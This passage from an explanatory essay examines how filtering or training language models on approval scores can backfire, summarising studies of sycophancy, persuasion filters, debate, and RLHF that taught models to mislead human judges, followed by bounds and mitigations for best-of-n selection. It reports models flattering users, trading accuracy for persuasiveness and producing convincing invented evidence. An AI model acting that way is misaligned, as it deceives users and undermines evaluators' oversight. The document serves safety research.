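Sharma and colleagues came closer to that question by filtering. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and selected the best of up to 32 with the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. (A preference model is a reward model that learns from comparisons. This one had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.) They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

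- changing a factual answer to match the user's suggestion
- repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem
- judging an argument more kindly when the user likes it

Harder selection reduced the first two kinds, so on these measures the highest-scoring answers were better than ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues describe the overall effect as mixed.

In a second version, the researchers put a short exchange before the text that the preference model scored. In this exchange, the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Selecting with this modified score consistently gave less sycophantic answers from the same base model, so the original score must have ranked some less sycophantic answers in the pool too low.

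The same preference model had a different effect in training. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the language model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about poems, whereas filtering had made this less likely. Its feedback also became more biased towards what users liked. The difference between filtering and training on repeated mistakes is what davidad would have predicted. But the two tests began with different models and may have applied very different amounts of selection pressure, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that training is worse.

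### The best of 4,096 flattering answers

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used much stronger selection. They collected 266 common misconceptions and prompted a model to agree convincingly with a user who believed one of them. Some of its answers corrected the user anyway. The researchers sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest, the top 0.02%.

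On average, this selection made the answers more truthful. But for the most difficult misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% under an ideal score that always prefers a truthful answer.

The ideal score can fail only when the pool contains no truthful answer, so about a quarter of the difficult misconceptions had none. In about half of the cases, a truthful answer was available but the preference model scored a sycophantic one above it, so a developer using that score would miss many good answers. The experiment doesn't show extremal failure, because selection improved the average answer and the researchers report no point at which further samples made it worse. Their prompt also made truthful answers unusually rare.

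Crowd-workers then compared a sycophantic answer, which a preference model had picked from 4,096 samples, with a truthful answer that explained the user's mistake. Five people judged each pair without using the internet. The workers tended to prefer the truthful answer, though less reliably when the misconception was difficult.

A correction seems to score much better when it explains the mistake. Claude 2's preference model scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but the sycophantic answer still scored higher for 45% of the most difficult misconceptions. In the example of the two medicines, the model might score a confident reassurance above "no, that isn't safe" but below a warning that describes what could happen.

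The comparison also favoured the false answers, because the researchers selected the most convincing of thousands of sycophantic answers but apparently gave the truthful ones no similar advantage. People still tended to prefer the truth, which supports davidad's expectation that answers that are both true and highly approved usually exist. This preference is weaker evidence that people accept unwelcome corrections, because the crowd-workers were judging a correction of someone else's belief. A user who has just stated the belief may like the correction less.

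### Filtering for political persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a filter during live conversations. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The three studies had 76,977 participants.

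For some participants, the researchers chose each of the model's replies by best-of-n. They had trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the base model wrote 12 candidate replies in the second study and 20 in the third, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. The paper calls this a form of "post-training", but the filter didn't change the model that wrote the candidates.

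The second study applied this filter to two open Llama models. It also tested fine-tuning the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

| Method | Change in persuasion (percentage points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |

Without either method, a conversation moved people by about 7.3 points, so filtering made the models about a third more persuasive. The loss of accuracy was small but very unlikely to be due to chance. A search-enabled language model checked the claims, and its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (0.84).

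This shows that filtering alone can make a model's outputs less accurate. But the researchers only compared no filtering with filtering a fixed number of candidates, so the result can't show whether accuracy rose before it fell. A reply's predicted persuasiveness may be a slightly misleading guide to its accuracy over the whole range, which would not be extremal Goodhart. The result also doesn't show that filtering is worse than training, because the two methods didn't reach the same score. Fine-tuning made the models more accurate but hardly more persuasive.

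The selection pressure was higher than in a single choice among 12 candidates because the filter was applied to every reply. Choosing the best of 12 moves each reply up to about 1.6 nats from the base model, or up to about 11 nats over an average conversation of seven turns. A filter that chose among whole conversations would need roughly 160,000 samples to reach the same divergence.

### Why the persuasive replies were less accurate

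The most persuasive replies tended to contain the most factual claims. Filtering added about 1.15 checkable claims per conversation to the Llama models' output. Prompting had a similar effect on other models. When told to rely on facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. But only 62% of these claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

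Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information in some conversations. Its claims in those conversations were 2.51 percentage points less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions tested, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

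These results suggest that a reply with many claims, all of them true, could have been just as persuasive. If so, the filter returned less accurate replies because these models made more mistakes when they included more facts. The same filter might not reduce accuracy if the base model could write detailed replies without making more mistakes.

Filtering had less effect on models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. It raised their persuasiveness by an average of 0.63 points, from a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' replies to a given message were more alike. When candidates differ little, selecting among them makes little difference, even if the score used is very good or very bad.

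Hackenburg and colleagues also examined the 500 conversations (less than 1% of the total) that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive. The predictions were based on the language model, the prompt and the other methods used.

| | Average condition | 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (percentage points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
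| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

These averages imply that a participant in one of the 500 conversations heard roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with roughly 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in an average conversation. A listener who could check the claims might find the persuasive conversation more useful despite its errors, while one who believed everything would leave with several more false beliefs.

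This is a real trade-off near the top of a measure based on people's reactions. However, the researchers chose among different models and prompts, whereas a filter chooses among one model's outputs. Persuasion also differs from approval, since people can change their minds after a conversation they wouldn't rate highly.

### One adviser or two

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that the effect of selecting for approval depends on whether somebody argues for the other side. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they weren't allowed to read, and language models that had the whole story argued for the answers.

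In a "consultancy", one model argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. In a "debate", two copies of a model argued for opposite answers and could criticise each other. Software marked which of their quotations really came from the story. The researchers sampled several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge, so the proxy was predicted approval and the true objective was a correct verdict.

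Language models acting as judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies as the number of samples (n) increased. The gain in persuasiveness levelled off beyond n = 16 for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater.

Accuracy fell in consultancies because selection helped wrong consultants more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at arguing for true answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for false ones. Suppose more samples raise a judge's agreement with right consultants from 90% to 92%, and with wrong consultants from 50% to 64%. The judge is right whenever she agrees with a right consultant or disagrees with a wrong one, so her accuracy falls from 70% to 64%.

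In this example, true answers remain more convincing than false ones. If selection went on until every consultant convinced the judge completely, she would be right half the time, the same as if she guessed. Approval would then favour neither true nor false answers, as at the right-hand edge of davidad's rectangle.

A filter for the patient's question might instead select from a pool that includes both drafts that say the medicines are safe together and drafts that say they aren't. With more samples, the best draft on each side would become more convincing. If the false side improved faster for long enough, its best draft would eventually win more often. The consultancy results make this a reasonable worry, but Khan and colleagues always selected among arguments for the same answer, so they didn't test it.

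### Human judges

The main test with people used 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 judgements. Here the researchers selected every argument from 16 samples.

| Judges | No adviser | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People who judged debates without being able to read the story were almost as accurate as people who could read it, who had scored 89% on difficult questions of this type in other researchers' work. Because n was always 16, this test doesn't show how selection pressure affected people. In a separate test, people judged debates less accurately when the debaters were weaker. That agrees with the results for language-model judges, but the weaker and stronger debaters were different models as well as having different amounts of selection.

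The judges' mistakes help explain why an opponent matters so much. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the false answer. The consultant could quote passages that seemed to support its answer and leave out the ones that refuted it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote the missing passages. Most mistakes in debates occurred when the debater arguing for the true answer chose its quotations badly.

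These results support the idea that a better judging process makes hard selection safer. A developer could try something similar with the patient's drafts by having one model argue that the medicines are safe to take together and another argue that they aren't, then showing the rater both arguments.

Debate would depend on evidence that the rater could trust. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges became less accurate when they saw the arguments without quotations, because a model arguing for the false answer could lie more easily. They expect that without verified evidence, the model could invent a version of the story in which its answer was true. Models debating a medical question would need a source to quote, such as a drug's official safety information.

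### Training a model on approval

Training produces the largest increase in wrong answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models using PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from Gao and colleagues' experiments. One model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

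For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots and a specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such texts. A program instead got full marks if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Training the model made them approve more of its outputs, but barely increased how often those outputs were correct.

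| What the model was trained on | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The first two columns show that nearly all the added approval went to wrong outputs. If the number of correct outputs had stayed the same, judges would have approved about 8, 11 and 14 more wrong ones for every 100 outputs in the three rows. Approvals of correct outputs rose by 1 in the first row, fell by 5 in the second and didn't change in the third.

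After training, the models' wrong answers became more consistent, and judges found their invented evidence more convincing. The wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a judge wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, the outputs improved, and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the score was the source of the problem.

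Even before training, people's approval of a program was an imperfect guide to whether it was correct. When the researchers checked their score, approval and correctness had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts. Passing the two easiest tests predicted people's verdicts better than correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59.

### Would a filter have made the same mistakes?

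A correct program passes every test for its problem, including the two easiest, so a filter that keeps only programs passing those two tests never discards a correct one. The filter therefore can't lower the share of programs that are correct. If 30% of the base model's programs were correct and 60% passed both tests, half of the programs that passed would be correct.

Wen and colleagues didn't try this filter, and the gain would depend on how many wrong programs it removed. It would probably remove quite a few, because the base model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Training on the same score barely improved correctness, although a filter would almost certainly have improved it.

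This is good evidence for davidad's claim that training can do damage that filtering avoids. Training was meant to raise the share of programs that passed the two tests. If it did, while the share of correct programs hardly changed, then a program that passed both tests was less likely to be correct after training than before. Filtering the base model's programs would leave that likelihood unchanged. The damage would therefore fit davidad's idea of causal Goodhart.

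The argument depends on this score never ranking a wrong program above a correct one. A reward model or a hurried person can make that mistake, so the argument doesn't apply to the two reward models used for the questions. Best-of-n with either model might have selected some of the same misleading arguments if the base model wrote them often enough.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. These differences also appear to come from training, but OpenAI hadn't published how its training of the two versions differed, so the comparison can't show whether approval was the cause. It also doesn't show what effect filtering the older version's outputs would have had.

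### How far up the approval scale the evidence reaches

None of these four research groups ranked a large pool of one model's answers by human approval and then measured their usefulness at the 90th, 99th and higher percentiles. That would most directly test whether the most approved answers are worse than those just below them. Sharma and colleagues examined answers far up a ranking, but a preference model produced the scores. The 500 most persuasive political conversations are closer to the top of a human measure, but they came from many combinations of model and prompt.

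Human approval is difficult to measure finely. If five people vote on each answer, only six scores are possible. An answer that 95% of people would approve gets all five votes 77% of the time, but one that 80% would approve still gets them 33% of the time. Answers with perfect scores therefore vary in how many people would approve them, and averaging their usefulness could hide a drop among the best-liked ones.

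Distinguishing answers with similar approval rates requires many more raters. In the earlier example of the two medicines, 95% of raters would approve the false reassurance and 90% the best correct answer. Reliably telling these two answers apart would take around 220 raters for each. At that rate, ranking 10,000 drafts would take more than two million ratings. Researchers could save most of this work by first using a reward model to find a few hundred promising drafts, but they would miss any well-liked drafts that the model scored too low.

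They would also need a broader measure of usefulness than factual accuracy. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a preprint on sycophancy, some recent benchmarks measure how quickly a model changes its position when a user keeps pushing, and others measure how much it flatters the user's self-image. An answer to the patient could contain only true statements and still harm her if it praised her caution so warmly that she never called her doctor.

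## How hard can one filter before it does harm?

A developer usually has to decide how hard to filter without knowing how useful the highest-scoring answers are. Even so, a simple argument shows that a threshold filter can add only a limited amount of harm. The argument comes from *Quantilizers* (2016), a paper by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about software agents that choose among actions. The abstract, quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes the danger of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction q of actions instead of taking the best one. Applied to a language model's outputs, this is a threshold filter.

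### The 1/q bound

Let c(y) be the harm that output y would do, which is never negative, and let C be the average harm of the base model's outputs. If the base model writes y with probability π₀(y), a filter that keeps a fraction q of outputs makes each kept output 1/q times as likely. Therefore

expected harm after filtering = (1/q) × Σ π₀(y)·c(y), summed over the kept outputs,

≤ (1/q) × Σ π₀(y)·c(y), summed over all outputs, = C/q.

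The second line follows because putting the discarded outputs back cannot decrease the sum. The proof assumes nothing about the score, so the bound holds even if the score was designed to pick the worst outputs.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 drafts for the patient contains a dangerous error. A filter that keeps the top 1% can make such errors at most 100 times as common, so at most 1 in 100 of its answers will contain one. The rate gets that high only if every dangerous draft scores in the top 1%.

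The bound doesn't limit how often common faults get through. If 5% of drafts are useless, a top-1% filter could return only useless drafts without violating the bound.

It is also not reassuring when harms are rare but very large. Suppose one draft in a billion would do a billion times as much harm as a wasted answer. The base model's average harm per draft then equals that of one wasted answer, and a top-1% filter could raise it to that of 100 wasted answers. The developer probably wouldn't know this, because she would have to examine about a billion drafts to find a harmful one.

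Even for less extreme harms, testing the base model gives weak assurance about filtered output. If 3,000 random drafts contain no dangerous error, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts do. After a top-1% filter, the rate could be almost 1 in 10. She would learn more by checking 3,000 drafts that passed the filter. If none contained a dangerous error, she could be 95% confident that the filtered rate was below 1 in 1,000. She would have to generate about 300,000 drafts to get them, but read only 3,000.

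### Why best-of-n reaches further

Best-of-n has a similar bound, with n in place of 1/q. A batch of n samples contains any particular output n·π₀(y) times on average, so selection can't make that output more than n times as likely. Best-of-100 and a top-1% filter therefore have the same worst case, but the filter's outputs score slightly higher, at the 99.5th percentile on average compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100. No other method with the same limit can reach a higher average percentile, because the filter makes the highest-scoring outputs the full 100 times as likely and discards everything else.

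The two methods differ more as the developer draws more samples. A top-1% filter keeps its limit of 100 however many samples she draws, while the limit for best-of-n grows with each one. She can get most of the threshold filter's protection by drawing n samples and returning one of the top k at random. Each sample then has at most a 1/k chance of being returned, so the limit is n/k. With 10,000 samples, choosing at random from the top 100 has a limit of 100, compared with 10,000 for taking the best. In Chan's million-sentence example, this would reduce the chance of returning the adversarial sentence from 1% to 0.01%.

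Repeated filtering quickly weakens the guarantee. In the political persuasion experiment, the filter chose the best of 12 candidates for each reply, over about seven turns. Each choice could make a reply up to 12 times as likely, so the filter could in principle have made a particular conversation 12⁷, or about 36 million, times as likely. A filter that kept the top 1% of whole conversations could make any one of them at most 100 times as likely.

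### Estimating a safe number of samples

These limits concern the worst case. A developer needs evidence about her own base model and score to find out where more samples stop helping on ordinary questions.

*Whether or Where?* tests a procedure for this on the 65 pairings of reward model and task in its survey. The researchers split each pairing's prompts in half. On one half, they checked whether the four top-scoring answers out of 32 were correct less often than the average answer. If so, they capped n at the value that worked best on that half; otherwise they left it at 32. They measured the result on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

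Compared with best-of-32, the cap raised the share of correct answers by an average of 0.0085 across all 65 pairings (95% interval 0.0019 to 0.0168). The gain averaged 0.092 in the six programming pairings whose top four answers were worse than average. Those six account for practically all of the overall improvement (6 × 0.092 / 65 ≈ 0.0085). About four-fifths of the improvement came from the four reward models whose best n was 1, for which not filtering worked best.

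A simpler test is to measure how often a reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. In the survey, this predicted where a cap would help almost as well as looking at the top answers did, and the small difference could be chance. Looking at the top answers should work better when a score is good overall but bad at the top. The preprint's simulations include such a case, but the surveyed reward models with bad top answers also ranked ordinary pairs badly.

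The procedure also needs the true value of thousands of answers. Each half of the programming task contains about 8,000 programs, 32 for each of about 250 prompts. A computer can test those automatically, but a pharmacist would have to read the patient's drafts. The developer would also have to repeat the work after changing the base model, because the same reward model can help with one model's programs and do harm with another's.

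Yano and colleagues propose a method for stopping early without any checked answers. As the scores for a question come in, it fits two overlapping bell curves to them, treating the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones. It then calculates n*, the number of samples at which the incorrect answers' top scores should catch up with those of the correct answers. It stops sampling once the number drawn reaches n*, provided that the curve with the lower mean is also the wider one.

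Yano and colleagues tested early stopping on the reward model whose accuracy had declined most often. On datasets where accuracy declined, early stopping gave higher accuracy than drawing all the planned samples, and it used far fewer of them. On datasets where accuracy kept rising, it did not improve accuracy. The result is promising, but they sorted the datasets into these groups after seeing how accuracy changed, which a developer couldn't do in advance.

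The method never stops before 32 samples because its approximation is poor for small batches, and that can be too late. In the earlier example where useful drafts score higher on average but useless ones vary more, best-of-n works best with 5 samples, returning a useful draft about 73% of the time. With 32 samples, the rate falls to about 59%. The method can also confuse the curves for correct and incorrect answers if most incorrect answers score higher than most correct ones. Yano and colleagues say this is rare in practice and add a safeguard against it.

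A developer who knew the shape of the score's error distribution could sometimes calculate the best n. *Whether or Where?* calculates it for an equal mix of useful and useless drafts with Student-t errors. The best n is 5 for errors with one degree of freedom, 11 for three and between 22 and 24 for five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changes these numbers. But the calculation depends on the shape of the distribution at its extremes, and a modest sample contains very few extreme errors.

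### Faults that testing cannot rule out

A fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ. Tests with smaller n can therefore miss it.

*Whether or Where?* turns this into a proof that no finite test can certify a filter for every n. For any measured curve that keeps rising up to the largest n tested, there is another curve that matches it as closely as one likes over that range but later falls back to the average of an unfiltered output. A fault in a small enough fraction of the top scores can produce this second curve. The preprint therefore advises developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of answers they sampled per prompt.

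Testing more prompts doesn't remove this limit. In a survey with 32 answers to each of 500 prompts, about 16 of the 16,000 answers should be in the top 0.1% for their prompt. But nobody can tell which 16, because the best of 32 answers to a prompt could fall anywhere in roughly the top tenth.

Generating more answers per prompt helps, and experts don't have to check them all. A developer could sample 10,000 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, score them with the reward model, and send only the top ten for each prompt to an expert. Those few thousand checks would reveal a serious fault in the top 0.1% of answers, but would still miss one in the top 0.001%.

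### Selecting less sharply

Soft best-of-n lets a developer filter less strongly without drawing fewer samples. It selects each sample with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the sample's percentile as a number between 0 and 1. When λ is zero, every sample is equally likely to be selected, and as λ increases, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing λ. The average true value rises with λ as long as true value and percentile have a positive covariance among the selected outputs. Once the covariance reaches zero, selecting harder stops helping. HedgeTune searches for that point using a sample of answers whose true values the developer has obtained once, perhaps from a more expensive model. Developers can use the same idea to choose n for ordinary best-of-n.

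In addition to the test with deliberately reversed scores, which showed a gain of roughly 10%, the researchers applied soft selection to their small trained reward models, where it reached the highest true value without the later decline. When the score was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero, which effectively turned the filter off. HedgeTune assumes that the curve has only one turning point, so it could settle on a minor peak if the curve has several.

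Most of the benefit may come from choosing the right strength, whichever method one uses. Consider again the example where usefulness rises steadily up to the 99th percentile and then drops to 0.3:

| Selection rule | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Soft selection from a very large batch, best λ (about 13) | 0.838 |
| Best of 12 | 0.844 |
| Random choice from the top 12% | 0.882 |
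| Random choice between the 98th and 99th percentiles | 0.985 |

Soft selection does far better than best-of-1,000 but slightly worse than best-of-12, which needs very few samples. The rule in the last row does best because it excludes the faulty outputs. But using it requires knowing where the fault begins, and if there were no fault, the rule would discard the best answers.

### Distrusting unusual answers

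Another approach assumes that a high score is less trustworthy when selection has moved far from the base model's ordinary outputs. Researchers call this pessimism. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a pessimistic rule that penalises the χ² divergence from the base model. For a score U, the ideal version multiplies an output's probability by

(U − a)/β if U is above a, and by 0 otherwise.

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and a is the cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor grows linearly above the cutoff, so a score 10 points above it counts 10 times as much as a score 1 point above it. With a KL penalty and a τ of 1, the higher score would count about 8,100 times as much.

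If scores have a maximum, so does this factor, and drawing more samples doesn't increase it. The rule therefore resembles a threshold filter with a fixed q, and the paper proves that its performance doesn't get worse as n grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* objects that the rule is too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones. For most combinations of base model and reward model, the rule struggled to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

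*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes lowering the scores of individual answers instead. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers generated by the base model. The network should predict badly when an answer is unlike those it has seen. They subtracted a multiple of its squared error, a penalty they call "caution", from each answer's score and selected the answer with the highest result.

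They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model and selected from up to 512 answers for each problem. The test sets were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH-500) and a difficult set of mixed reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

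| Problem set | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BBH-Hard and raised peak accuracy on all three sets, but accuracy at n = 512 was still below its peak on every set. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer gave better results, so the penalty there was partly making up for the reward model's very poor scoring.

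Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In the paper's example, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer without the required final line. With caution, which penalises unfamiliar answers, a short, correct answer in the right format ranked highest. This penalty works well when good answers look alike, as they do in school mathematics. It could do harm where the best answer is an unusual one, such as a new research idea.

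The small network also has to make larger errors on unusual answers than on typical ones. A larger network predicted the reward model's representations better, but accuracy at the largest n was about 80% instead of 82%, because the larger network predicted unusual answers too well for its errors to single them out.

Best-of-Tails, Hsu and colleagues' method, adjusts how cautiously it filters for each prompt. It uses the Hill estimator, which divides each of the highest scores by a cutoff just below them and averages the logarithms of the ratios. If the cutoff is 5 and the top three scores are 10, 8 and 6, the estimate is 0.45, which suggests a heavy tail. If the top three scores are instead 5.3, 5.2 and 5.1, the estimate is only 0.04. The method then uses the estimate to choose a penalty from a family that includes KL and χ².

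Best-of-Tails has the practical advantage of needing no checked answers. But it can't distinguish a heavy tail of correct answers from a heavy tail of incorrect ones, so its filtering may be needlessly cautious when the correct answers have the heavier tail.

### Using more than one score

An older remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried selecting drafts by their lowest score, and by their average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. These cautious rules nearly eliminated the decline in their best-of-n experiments. If three reward models each have an independent 1% chance of overrating a certain bad draft, the chance that even its lowest score is too high is one in a million.

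Reward models trained on similar data rarely make independent mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce Goodhart failures but don't eliminate them, because the members often make the same errors. If every reward model in an ensemble learned from raters who liked confident reassurance, they will all give "yes, that's fine" a high score.

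In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant recommends choosing with one proxy and then checking the choice with an independent one. The second proxy can be noisy, provided its errors average zero and are independent of the first proxy's. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.8, the outputs in the top 1% have an average score of 2.67 but an average true value of 2.13. A second score with independent errors would average 2.13 on the same outputs, because the filter didn't use that score to select them. A developer could detect the shortfall this way without knowing any output's exact true value.

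The second score stops being an independent check if the developer keeps filtering until an answer passes it. It is then part of the filter, which also favours answers that the second score overrates. For the patient's drafts, a reward model could choose the answer and a pharmacist could review a random sample of the chosen answers. Those reviews would still give a fair estimate of the chosen answers' quality as long as the developer didn't use them to pick which drafts to show.

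### How much selection is needed?

Jenner expected extremal problems under strong enough selection, but he agreed with davidad if a milder filter is sufficient. Even when the score is well behaved, the benefit of more samples grows much more slowly than the worst-case risk. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.8, the figures are:

| Samples, n | Average true value (standard deviations above the mean) | Largest possible increase in a rare harm |
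|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 10 times |
| 100 | 2.01 | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 1,000 times |
| 10,000 | 3.08 | 10,000 times |

The first 10 samples bring almost as much benefit as the next 990 (1.23 compared with 1.36).

Several of the experiments described earlier chose among only 12 to 100 candidates. AI companies have sometimes used more to get high benchmark results. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported a result for o1 on a mathematics competition that used a learned score to rank 1,000 samples. Anthropic's *Claude's Extended Thinking* (2025) reported a result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions that used a learned score and computing equivalent to 256 samples. Neither result shows how hard a company filters the answers it gives to ordinary users. But when a filter selects the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples, a fault in only the top 0.1% of scores would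 affect most of the answers selected.

The number of samples a developer needs depends mainly on how often the base model writes a good enough answer. If 30% of its drafts for the patient are good enough, 9 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one. At a rate of 5%, the developer needs 59 samples, and at 1 in 1,000, about 3,000. A better base model therefore makes filtering safer even with the same reward model, because the developer no longer has to rely on the reward model's very highest scores.
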